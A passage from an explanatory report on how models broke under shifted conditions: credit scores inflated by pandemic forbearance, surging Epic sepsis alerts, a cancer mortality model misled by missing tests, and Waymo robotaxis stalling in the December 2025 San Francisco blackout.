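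Lenders were slow to act on the higher scores. Goodman and colleagues found that applicants with low scores were less successful in getting new credit in 2020 than before, so lenders' caution limited their risk for a time. That caution weakened in 2021, as banks issued cards to people with lower scores. Stavins (2025), in *Are Recently Issued Credit Card Accounts More Risky?*, found that nearly 6% of the cards opened in 2022 were delinquent a year later, compared with just over 4% of those from 2019. Banks began tightening their standards in the second half of 2022, and by the end of 2024 the average new cardholder had a higher score than before the pandemic.

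### Banks and online lenders that used machine learning

In August 2020, 35% of the banks surveyed by the Bank of England, only about nine banks, said that their machine learning models had got worse. The survey counted banks rather than models, and the published result does not separate credit scoring from uses such as fraud detection. The survey also came too early to settle much about lending, because the true error of a model that predicts default over two years cannot be known after five months. The banks that reported a decline may have measured it or only expected it, and some of the other 65% may have had a problem that they could not yet see.

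None of the American studies of delinquency separates lenders that used machine learning from those that used simpler scores. *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring* (Breeden, 2025) cites research on marketplace lending, in which online platforms match borrowers with investors. The probability of default rose from 5.6% before the pandemic to 7.9% during it, an increase of about 40%, while recorded delinquency on most household debt was falling. There is no comparison with similar borrowers at lenders that used other methods, so the increase doesn't establish whether the platforms' models made the losses larger.

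Breeden also reports that during the pandemic many lenders replaced their own advanced models with simple rules based on the credit bureau's score. This removed one source of error but left the lenders dependent on a score that forbearance had raised. The main system and its backup were therefore exposed to a common-cause failure, in which a single event impairs both.

### Taking the pandemic out of the training data

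Developers of a new credit model have to decide what to do with records from 2020 and 2021. According to Breeden, who works for a modelling firm, most organisations either leave those years out or include them without adjustment. Leaving them out wastes data, and including them unadjusted may lead the model to rate risky borrowers as safe.

Breeden's alternative borrows age-period-cohort analysis from the study of disease and population. It separates the effect of a loan's age from the effect of the calendar month and the effect of when the lender made the loan. The method has four steps:

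1. Arrange the data so that each loan has one row for every month, up to the month in which it ends or first becomes 60 days late. The second of these counts as a default.
2. Split the log-odds of default into three curves, F(a) + G(v) + H(t). F depends on the loan's age a, G on the date v when the lender made it, and H on the calendar month t. H captures whatever made defaults more or less common in that month, whether a recession or a relief programme.
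3. Settle an ambiguity. A loan's age is always the current date minus its starting date, so the data alone can't show which curve a steady trend belongs to. Breeden assumes that H has no long-run trend, which is reasonable for records that span several recessions.
4. Fit the credit model with F and H held fixed: log-odds of default = F(a) + H(t) + c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + …, where each s is a fact about the borrower or the loan, such as the ratio of debt to income, and each c is its weight.

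An invented example shows what the fixed curves do. In an ordinary month, 1 in 100 borrowers of type A default and 1 in 400 of type B. Relief cuts the odds of default to about a quarter. A lender's records of type A come mostly from relief months and those of type B mostly from ordinary ones, so both show a default rate of about 1 in 400. A model without H therefore gives the two types the same risk. If H is lower by ln 4, or 1.39, in the relief months, it accounts for the lower default rate in those months, and the model gives type A four times type B's odds of default.

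Breeden tested the method with two kinds of model on 30-year mortgages from Fannie Mae, a company that buys home loans from lenders. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, as in step 4. Boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. Breeden scored the models by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a model orders loans at random and 1 if it orders them perfectly. Including the fixed curves raised the Gini by about 0.28 on data from 2020–21, for example from 0.46 to 0.73, but made little difference to most models in other periods.

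The large gain probably arose because the fixed curves gave the model information about which months of 2020 and 2021 had many defaults, so it could rank loans in bad months above loans in good ones. This would not help a lender choose between two people who apply on the same day. Breeden instead attributes the gain to the curves helping the model learn lasting differences between borrowers. But in a March 2025 draft, he shows that models trained only on loans from 2016–17 or 2018–19 also gained 0.28 when tested on 2020–21, even though their training data contained no pandemic effects to remove. The test also used the actual values of H, which nobody would have known in advance.

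A fairer test of the cleaning is to train a model on 2020–21 and use it in other years:

| Gini of models trained on 2020–21 | Logistic regression, without curves | Logistic regression, with curves | Boosted trees, without curves | Boosted trees, with curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on 2016–17 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Tested on 2018–19 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Tested on 2022–23 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

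The method did not help logistic regression but clearly helped the boosted trees, which are flexible enough to pick up accidental patterns from an unusual period. But the cleaned pandemic data were still no better than older data. Boosted trees trained on 2016–17 had a Gini of 0.61 on the loans of 2018–19, against 0.55 for those trained on 2020–21. A lender with plenty of earlier records could have left out the pandemic data without much harm to its model. Breeden reports larger benefits for smaller sets of car, card and personal loans, but those results are unpublished.

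The mortgage data may also be free of masked labels. Fannie Mae publishes its loan records for investors, and reports to investors continued to show unpaid loans in forbearance as delinquent. If the published records did the same, they show a burst of defaults during the pandemic rather than a lull. The method can adjust for either a rise or a fall in defaults, as long as the change affects all borrowers alike. It can't recover defaults missing from the records, and a single curve H can't correct for forbearance that hid more defaults among low-score borrowers than among high-score ones.

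### When student-loan delinquencies returned

The student-loan pause lasted 43 months, until September 2023. For another year, the government did not report missed payments to credit bureaus. Delinquencies began to appear on credit records only in the first quarter of 2025, when the share of student debt recorded as seriously delinquent rose from below 1% to nearly 8%.

The New York Fed had anticipated this because its economists combined credit records with the government's own loan data to estimate a "shadow" delinquency rate. As with mortgages, the second set of records contained information missing from the first. They estimated that by the end of the reporting pause, borrowers were at least 30 days behind on 15.6% of student debt, slightly more than at any time in the two years before the pandemic.

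Once the missed payments appeared, more than 2.2 million people saw their scores fall by over 100 points in a single quarter, and more than a million of them lost at least 150.

| Score before the delinquency appeared | Newly delinquent borrowers | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 3.2 million | −74 |
| 620–719 | 2.0 million | −140 |
| 720 and above | 0.4 million | −177 |

These drops were about as large as those that followed a new student-loan delinquency between 2016 and 2019. The scoring model was responding as it always had, but its inputs had left out missed student-loan payments for several years, so lenders saw scores that did not reflect whether people could pay those loans. About 2.4 million of these borrowers had scores above 620, and many of those would have qualified for a new card, car loan or mortgage until the delinquency appeared.

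Several borrowers commented on the New York Fed's post that they had received no bill before their scores dropped. These comments are anecdotal, but they suggest that some of the new delinquencies reflected confusion about the restart rather than an inability to pay. If so, a sudden fall in a score may overstate the risk, just as the earlier rise understated it.

Many other borrowers really were in financial difficulty. Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026) estimates that 3.6 million borrowers defaulted on federal student loans between October 2025 and March 2026. Default takes about nine months of missed payments. These borrowers' average credit score fell from 567 in late 2024 to 476 a year later, and 56% of those with a credit card were behind on it too.

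A lender could not have identified most of these borrowers from their 2019 records. Only about one in four had been behind on a student loan that year, and nearly half had either not yet borrowed or had no payment due. Using 2019 scores instead of pandemic-era ones would have avoided the effects of forbearance but left out six years of changes in borrowers' lives.

The share of people with subprime scores rose from 19.0% at the end of 2024 to 20.0% by September 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2025), but remained below the pre-pandemic level of about 23%. In May 2026, the New York Fed's economists believed that the largest wave of student-loan defaults had passed. But most of the roughly 7 million borrowers from a repayment plan that the courts had blocked had not resumed payments, so their credit records still could not show whether they would be able to pay.

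## Hospital sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19

Sepsis usually starts with an infection, but much of the damage comes from the body's reaction, which can make the lungs, kidneys and other organs fail. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. Many American hospitals therefore use software that scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when a score is high. In the spring of 2020, the number of alerts rose sharply even though the hospitals had far fewer patients, and the University of Michigan's hospital turned off its alerts.

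### What the model reads

The hospital used the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the electronic health records company Epic Systems. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results and other information in the patient's record (MedCity News, 2021). *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, from IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, describes the score as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Michigan used 6, and many others use 5 or 6.

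A patient's record also shows what doctors have already done. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that when researchers used only data from before patients received tests or treatment, the model was no better than a coin toss. Much of its apparent accuracy may therefore have come from signs in the record that doctors already suspected sepsis.

Severe COVID-19 can cause fever, rapid breathing and organ failure, so a patient's readings can closely resemble those of someone with bacterial sepsis. In an invented example, 20 of 100 patients with fever and rapid breathing have bacterial sepsis. The pandemic then brings in 100 more patients with the same signs, of whom only 4 have it. The chance that a patient with these signs has bacterial sepsis falls from 20% to 12%, a change called concept shift.

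Some COVID-19 patients had sepsis caused by the virus. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found it in 28.2% of hospital stays by infected patients at five Massachusetts hospitals. An alert for such a patient could be correct but not very useful, since antibiotics don't work against viruses.

### More alerts from fewer patients

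*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts in four health systems based in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri from 3 November 2019 to 25 April 2020. It used an alert threshold of 6, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and lined up the hospitals' records by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
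|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. In the eight weeks before the first case, daily alerts had stayed between 863 and 983. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at larger hospitals, but the pattern was more mixed at smaller ones.

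Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer of their healthier patients. Losing these patients could raise the share of patients with an alert, but not the number of alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen only to 953/6,634, or 14%. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker or whom the model wrongly scored as sicker. The timing also suggests two separate causes. Most of the fall in patient numbers came first. Between the second and third weeks, alerts then rose by 31% while patient numbers fell by only 3%.

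Wong and colleagues did not check whether the alerts were correct, so it is unclear how many of the extra alerts were false alarms. They add that even correct alerts may not have suited COVID-19 patients, because many hospitals' sepsis procedures are designed for bacterial infections. They also did not measure alert fatigue, the tendency of staff to stop responding when they receive too many alerts.

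### The hospital that turned its alerts off

The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the decision in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The hospital's clinical AI committee, which one of them chaired, therefore took the model out of use.

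The letter doesn't report how many alerts were false. The study of 24 hospitals, published four months later, said only that a shift in the data could have caused the increase. Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan committee, was an author of both. The rise in alerts is well documented, but the claim that they were false rests on the judgement of the hospital's own staff.

The model had also performed poorly before the pandemic. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a Michigan study of almost 40,000 hospital stays in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and often raised false alarms. The data came from 2018 and 2019, although DHInsights links the results to COVID-19.

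Turning off the alerts may have harmed patients. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. But those studies covered various systems in emergency departments, while Michigan's threshold of 6 applied to patients already admitted. Neither Finlayson and colleagues nor Wong and colleagues compared how Michigan's patients fared with and without the alerts, so it is unknown whether the model was a failure multiplier.

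### How alert load reduces attention

Someone has to check the patient after each alert, and the pandemic left hospital staff with less time to do so. If staff have T hours a day for these checks, each check takes t hours, and a share a of N patients triggers an alert, then

share of alerts checked = T / (t × a × N), up to a maximum of 100%.

On a hypothetical ward of 50 patients, 10% trigger a sepsis alert each day. Nurses have three hours a day for checks, and each check takes half an hour, so they can check all five patients and have time for one more. During the first wave, the ward has only 40 patients, but 25% of them trigger an alert each day, and nurses have only two hours for checks. They can check four of the ten patients, or 40%. If nurses still had three hours, they could check 60% of the ten, and if there were still only five alerts, they could check 80% of them in two hours.

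Suppose one alert in five is correct, both before and during the wave. Nurses used to find one case of sepsis a day from the alerts. Now there are two correct alerts a day, but nurses who check the flagged patients in no particular order find an average of only 0.8 cases. If they would have found one case in the same two hours using their own judgement, the alerts are reducing the number of cases they find. The same calculation applies to other teams that respond to requests from software, such as remote operators who assist robotaxis.

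Alerts can increase even if the model ranks patients as well as before. A common measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If COVID-19 added three points to every patient's score, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but patients who would have scored 3, 4 or 5 would now score at least 6 and trigger alerts. Credit scores also rose generally during the pandemic, which made any fixed cut-off less strict.

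A good ranking can still help if staff use it. If the two patients with sepsis are among the four with the highest scores, nurses who start at the top will find both. Raising the threshold until only those four trigger an alert would have the same effect. But if the new disease has also made the ranking less accurate, either approach could leave the patients with sepsis unchecked.

Staff shortages are probably one reason sepsis patients did worse in overloaded hospitals. *Hospital strain during the COVID-19 pandemic and outcomes* analysed 5.9 million hospital stays for sepsis between 2016 and 2021. In weeks when more than 40% of a hospital's inpatients had COVID-19, White patients' odds of death or serious complications were 1.9 times as high as before the pandemic. The study did not examine alerts, so it can't show whether they contributed.

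### When missing tests look like good health

By contrast, a cancer model at the University of Pennsylvania flagged too few patients. It uses more than 150 items from the health record to estimate a patient's risk of dying within 180 days. If the risk is at least 10%, it prompts the doctor to consider discussing the patient's wishes for future care. In *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied its predictions for 237,336 appointments at 18 cancer clinics in 2019 and 2020. They compared the period before March 2020 with June to December 2020, leaving out the first three months of the pandemic as a transition.

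| | January 2019–February 2020 | June–December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of patients who died whom the model had flagged) | 58.8% | 42.3% |
| Appointments flagged as high-risk | 35.0% | 28.2% |
| Average predicted risk of death | 13.2% | 11.0% |
| Recorded death rate within six months | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Appointments with no laboratory tests in the preceding six months | 17.7% | 24.1% |
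| Appointments by phone or video | 0.01% | 26.4% |

Sensitivity fell by 28% in relative terms, close to the 30% decline that New America's article reported for what is probably the same program. Parikh and colleagues calculated sensitivity using each patient's first appointment in each period. When they used a random appointment instead, sensitivity still fell, from 71.5% to 59.8%.

The likely explanation is that the model had learned to treat missing tests as a sign of good health. Doctors normally order fewer tests for patients who seem well, so patients without recent results rarely die soon afterwards. During the pandemic, people also missed tests because they were afraid to visit a clinic or had been told to stay at home. Their records had the same blank entries, even though their health had not improved. In late 2020, the model's average predicted risk was 1.5% for appointments without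 recent tests and 14.0% for those with them.

Suppose 100 patients each have a 15% risk of death, which their blood tests would normally reveal. If they skip the tests and the model estimates each patient's risk at 1.5%, it predicts one or two deaths when about 15 will occur. No doctor receives a prompt, because every estimate is below the 10% threshold.

Developers sometimes design a model to treat missing measurements as normal. The veterans' risk score studied by Kolla and colleagues groups a missing pulse reading with pulses of 60 to 90 beats per minute, and a missing blood pressure reading with normal ones. When Dutta and colleagues set up a newer version of Epic's sepsis model, they treated a missing entry for oxygen delivery as "room air", meaning the patient was receiving no extra oxygen.

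Missing tests explain only part of the fall in the cancer model's predictions. Before the pandemic, the average predicted risk was about 16% for appointments with recent tests and 1.5% for those without. If only the share without tests had changed, the overall average would have fallen by about 0.9 percentage points, or roughly two-fifths of the actual fall. Most of the rest came from lower predictions for patients with tests. These patients may have had fewer tests than usual or been less ill. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that their data did not cover every aspect of patients' health. The switch to phone and video appointments probably had little direct effect, because their average predicted risk was only slightly lower than that of in-person visits.

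The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), adds that the model's overall ranking and calibration (the agreement between predicted and actual risk) did not decline markedly. This may be because the average prediction and the recorded death rate fell by similar proportions, 17% and 14% in the preprint, even as the model missed more of the patients who died. A hospital that monitored only these averages would have seen little sign of this problem.

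Such models also had difficulty with patients who received little care in other circumstances. *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization* found that in 36.1% of cancer deaths, the predicted risk rose only very close to death. These patients had fewer appointments near death than the others, and having fewer tests may partly explain the late rise. But some patients with frequent appointments followed the same pattern, so more testing would not have raised the predicted risk earlier in every case.

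Too few alerts are also harder to notice than too many. Michigan's nurses complained about the excess alerts within weeks, but a doctor who receives no prompt sees no problem to report. Parikh and colleagues published their first results in March 2022, two years after the pandemic began.

### What monitoring had found by 2026

Hospitals can monitor a model for data shifts without waiting to see which patients die. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The model predicted deaths in hospital within two weeks, and a statistical test checked whether its recent outputs differed from earlier ones. The test found no shift when applied to the pandemic as a single period, but it found one in April 2020 when applied to a moving 14-day window. Updating the model whenever the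 test detected a shift improved its performance during the pandemic. At one hospital, changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests also produced detectable shifts.

An official measure can stay stable while the model behind it gets worse. The US Veterans Health Administration tracks the share of patients flagged as high-risk by its model who receive palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms of serious illness. Kolla and colleagues found that this share fell only from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. But among the flagged veterans who received palliative care, the share who neither died nor were hospitalised within 90 days of their score rose from 61.2% to 69.1%. The measure therefore increasingly counted people who were not at high risk in the near term.

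Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, which had used antibiotics as an input. All four systems, including Michigan, used the first version for live alerts until they adopted the second, so Michigan must have turned its alerts back on before November 2024.

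Staff using the new version would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce their number but not make them more accurate. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting.

Missing measurements also remain a problem. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that first hour without a blood count, so the model could give no reliable warning. A disaster that slowed laboratory testing could increase this share.

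Monitoring also depends on how a hospital defines sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested the new version against three standard definitions and obtained AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 for the same patients. Two of the definitions rely partly on whether doctors ordered cultures (tests for microbes) and antibiotics. If doctors order these more often as a precaution during a pandemic, recorded sepsis cases could rise even if real cases do not, and the model's measured accuracy would change as a result.

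Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* noted that Epic's original tool had not needed review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). There was no central system for reporting harm from its errors. In August 2025, Kolla and colleagues proposed that models like these should be audited regularly to keep their certification, much as the FDA requires monitoring of drugs after approval. They also recommended that hospitals warn staff immediately when a model's performance changes enough to affect care. That month, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

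## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city. Traffic signals went dark, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. Waymo ran about 1,000 of these taxis in the city. They could cross a junction with dark signals, but they sometimes sent a request for a person in a remote office to confirm that it was safe, and waited for the reply. That evening, too many of them sent these requests at once.

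### From noon to the suspension of service

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses driverless passenger services, asked what had happened. Waymo (2026) replied in a filing on 30 January. Two weeks later, the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments gave evidence in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | Waymo's account | The city's records |
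|---|---|---|
| 12 p.m. | Some signals are dark, but cars cross them without notable problems | |
| 2:20 p.m. | | Firefighters arriving at the substation have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power | Dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for emergency services |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for human confirmation rise well above normal, and replies slow down | |
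| 5:14–5:28 p.m. | | A stopped Waymo car blocks an ambulance, and the city asks Waymo to move it |
| 5:32–5:53 p.m. | | A Waymo car blocks a street near a fire, and a dispatcher waits on hold |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars | The city calls again about the ambulance |
| 6–8 p.m. | | Reports of problem cars reach their peak |

Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

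Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. According to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days after the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, or about eight for each of the 829 cars, so the software could handle a dark signal. The change in the cars' inputs was mostly covariate shift, because dark signals became far more common while the right way to cross one stayed the same.

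### Why the cars stopped

California requires human drivers to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and Waymo designs its cars to do the same. In some cases, the car first sends a request to a remote assistant and waits for a reply. The assistant checks that it is safe and appropriate to go, but doesn't steer the car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* explains that the assistant sends advice, and the car then normally drives on by itself.

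Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and says they worked well in smaller outages. But the number of requests depends on both the size of the fleet and the size of the outage. If N cars are on the road, each reaches d dark signals a minute, and a share q of these encounters leads to a request, then

requests per minute = N × d × q.

If a fleet grows from 100 cars to 1,000 and an outage darkens 30% of the city's signals instead of 3%, the cars send 100 times as many requests, even if they are no more cautious than before.

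Others suggested explanations before Waymo gave its own. Experts quoted by Axios suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile phone connection between the cars and the remote staff. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* raised that possibility and two others: the cars' software might have rejected the remote staff's advice, or Waymo might have had too little capacity to answer requests or a poor system for managing them. Waymo's account supports the capacity explanation. It doesn't mention lost connections, but Axios reported that the blackout had knocked out mobile networks, so lost connections may have added to the delays.

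### How the wait grows

Suppose that cars normally send four requests a minute and the remote staff can answer eight. In a small outage, the cars send seven a minute, and the staff still keep up. In a large one, the cars send 10, so the number of cars waiting grows by two every minute. If staff answer requests in order, a car that sends a request t minutes after the surge began will wait

(10 − 8) × t / 8 = t/4 minutes.

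| Time since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for a car that sends a request now |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 16 | 2 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 60 | 7.5 minutes |
| 55 minutes | 110 | nearly 14 minutes |
| 2 hours | 240 | 30 minutes |

Each car behaves as its designers intended, and each assistant works as fast as usual. Waits stay short until requests exceed eight a minute, so the problem doesn't show up in the small outage. Above that rate, even a small excess makes the queue grow for as long as the surge lasts.

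The queue also outlasts the surge. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting. If requests then fall to six a minute, the queue shrinks by only two cars a minute and takes another hour to clear. This may help explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. After the suspension, cars without passengers still had to cross dark junctions to park or reach a depot.

A real queue would be less regular. Waiting cars send no new requests, which slows the queue's growth, but they also hold up the cars behind them, some of which may then need help. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. The order of replies matters in such a jam, because a car at the back cannot move until the one in front does. Smith therefore warns that managing the queue badly can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

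Hospital staff faced a similar overload when sepsis alerts multiplied in 2020. Nurses could leave an alert unchecked and go to another patient, whereas a robotaxi that gets no answer stays in the road.

### What counts as a stop

Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo recorded 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area. The CPUC defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and Waymo had to send people to retrieve the rest.

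The figure of more than 1,500 counts stops, not cars. SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency, described it as the number of stalled robotaxis, but only 829 were in the area, an average of nearly two stops per car. Not every stop happened at a dark signal. Waymo says the total may include stops caused by congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour or a stationary vehicle ahead. It adds that nobody can be certain a car needed help without an expert review of each stop.

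For these reasons, dividing 1,593 stops by 7,000 dark signals would not give a failure rate. Waymo has not published how many stops occur on an ordinary Saturday, so it is unclear how many of the 1,593 were due to the blackout.

However, the count leaves out shorter stops and doesn't show how long the longer ones lasted. At two minutes each, they would add up to 53 hours, but the true total must be higher. The 96% figure doesn't show that the delays were short either. In the invented queue, every request sent after the first eight minutes waits more than two minutes, so about 520 of the 600 requests in the first hour would count as stoppage events. All of them could end with the car driving on by itself. A company could then truthfully report that no car had needed retrieval, even though some had blocked a junction for a quarter of an hour.

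### The city's evidence

SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city counted only incidents that someone had reported with a specific location, so its total is compatible with Waymo's 1,593 stops. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one delayed a vehicle by 41 minutes. Transport staff reported more cases to their control centre but were too busy to write them all down.

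The incidents that could most clearly have caused harm involved emergency crews. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 p.m., the fire department sent crews to a burning building near Grant Avenue, and the city told robotaxi companies to keep their cars out of the area. The first crew arrived in four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another unit on its way there. SFMTA doesn't report what happened to the patient or whether the fire did more damage as a result.

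Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFMTA, the dispatcher was on hold for most of that call, though several news reports said the hold itself lasted 53 minutes. The other 30 calls averaged less than three and a half minutes. The dispatchers were handling about 40% more emergency calls at the time than on an average day, most of them unrelated to robotaxis.

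At a hearing in March, Waymo said the same surge in requests for remote assistance had slowed answers on its hotline. The hotline was supposed to help when a car had stopped and nobody at Waymo had moved it. The overload was therefore a common-cause failure, in which the blackout impaired both the usual way of freeing a car and the backup.

Some of the differences between the two accounts disappear on closer inspection:

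- **Cars retrieved by hand.** SFMTA estimated up to 64 retrievals, which is 4% of 1,593. SFCTA later reported at least 63, and 63 retrievals would mean that 96.05% of the stops ended without one. The two sides therefore seem to agree. But Waymo's figure includes cars parked out of the way of traffic, so not all of them were blocking a road.
- **Cars moved by emergency crews.** Waymo knew of two cases in which crews had switched a car to manual control and moved it. The city's filing refers to at least four incidents in which crews documented moving a car, and says that they probably didn't document every case. Waymo may not have learned of some of these, but the published records don't settle the difference.
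- **When the trouble began.** Waymo says that its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first hours. The city's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told the hearing that problems had begun almost immediately. Both statements could be true, because a car can stop for reasons other than a dark signal, and the city's records don't explain why a car was in the firefighters' way at 2:20 p.m.

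The length of the stops remains unknown. SFMTA asked Waymo for the duration and location of each stop so that the city could plan for future emergencies. Waymo had first claimed that even the total number of stops was confidential, but then released it voluntarily. At the hearing, its representatives declined to say how long stopped cars had obstructed traffic.

The city also accepts that it can't fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the blackout. Dark traffic signals would have caused congestion even without Waymo cars on the road, and the city's light-rail system had to reduce service too.

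### A failure of operations

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this did not look like a software failure in the cars. He called it an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. Waymo's later explanation of the surge in requests fits his judgement well. But software and management are not clearly separate here, because the rule for when a car should send a request is part of its software, and Waymo later changed that software to reduce the number of requests.

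Koopman also thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. By Waymo's own account, it waited almost an hour after requests surged. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo attributed the delay at the hearing to overly optimistic estimates from the utility company PG&E of when power would return, and to its own procedure of letting passengers finish their trips. That procedure explains why Waymo didn't cancel trips in progress, but not why it kept accepting new ones.

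It is also unclear what prompted the suspension, as Waymo and San Francisco's mayor gave different but compatible accounts. Waymo cited street conditions and the city's advice to stay off the roads. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to leave the roads immediately, and that the company had complied.

Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge for its fleet. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, disagreed, telling Axios that California loses power all the time. The scale of the blackout may have been new to Waymo, but the company had already been hard to reach in an earlier emergency. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to its hotline, lasting a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

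Stopping when the software is uncertain can be a reasonable precaution for a single car, but hundreds of cars stopping in traffic lanes at once can cut off whole streets. Engineers use "minimal risk condition" to mean the safe state that a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue. Smith has argued for several years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as such a state. He suggests that a car that just pauses in a lane where a human driver wouldn't may not deserve to be classed as fully able to drive without human help.

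### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden rises in remote assistance requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as having a blackout. Cars in a marked region have more information about the dark signals they meet and send fewer requests. They may not need to contact remote assistance at all, Waymo's Chinmay Jain explained in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

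In the invented queue, if the second change prevented three of every 10 requests, the cars would send seven a minute and the staff could keep up. Hiring enough people to answer 10 a minute would stop the queue from growing but wouldn't shorten one that already existed. The alert gives managers more time. If they acted 10 minutes into the surge, 20 cars would be waiting, compared with 110 after 55 minutes.

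Both changes have limits. Waymo created the confirmation checks to keep its cars from entering a junction when they shouldn't. Removing a check means relying more on the car's software, and Waymo has not published evidence of how safely the cars cross dark junctions without the check. Someone must also notice the blackout and mark the right area. And the change deals only with dark signals, whereas an earthquake could also cause a surge of requests about rubble, closed roads and damaged bridges.

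Waymo also told the hearing that it had given hotline staff more training, introduced a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first, and made sure the city could always reach it during large emergencies. In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, Sam Cooper, the manager of Waymo's incident response programme, concedes that the company did not communicate well with the city.

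Waymo has been less open about its capacity. It told the hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but its representatives declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars or say when it would increase. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate how large a surge the company could now handle.

### What regulators did in 2026

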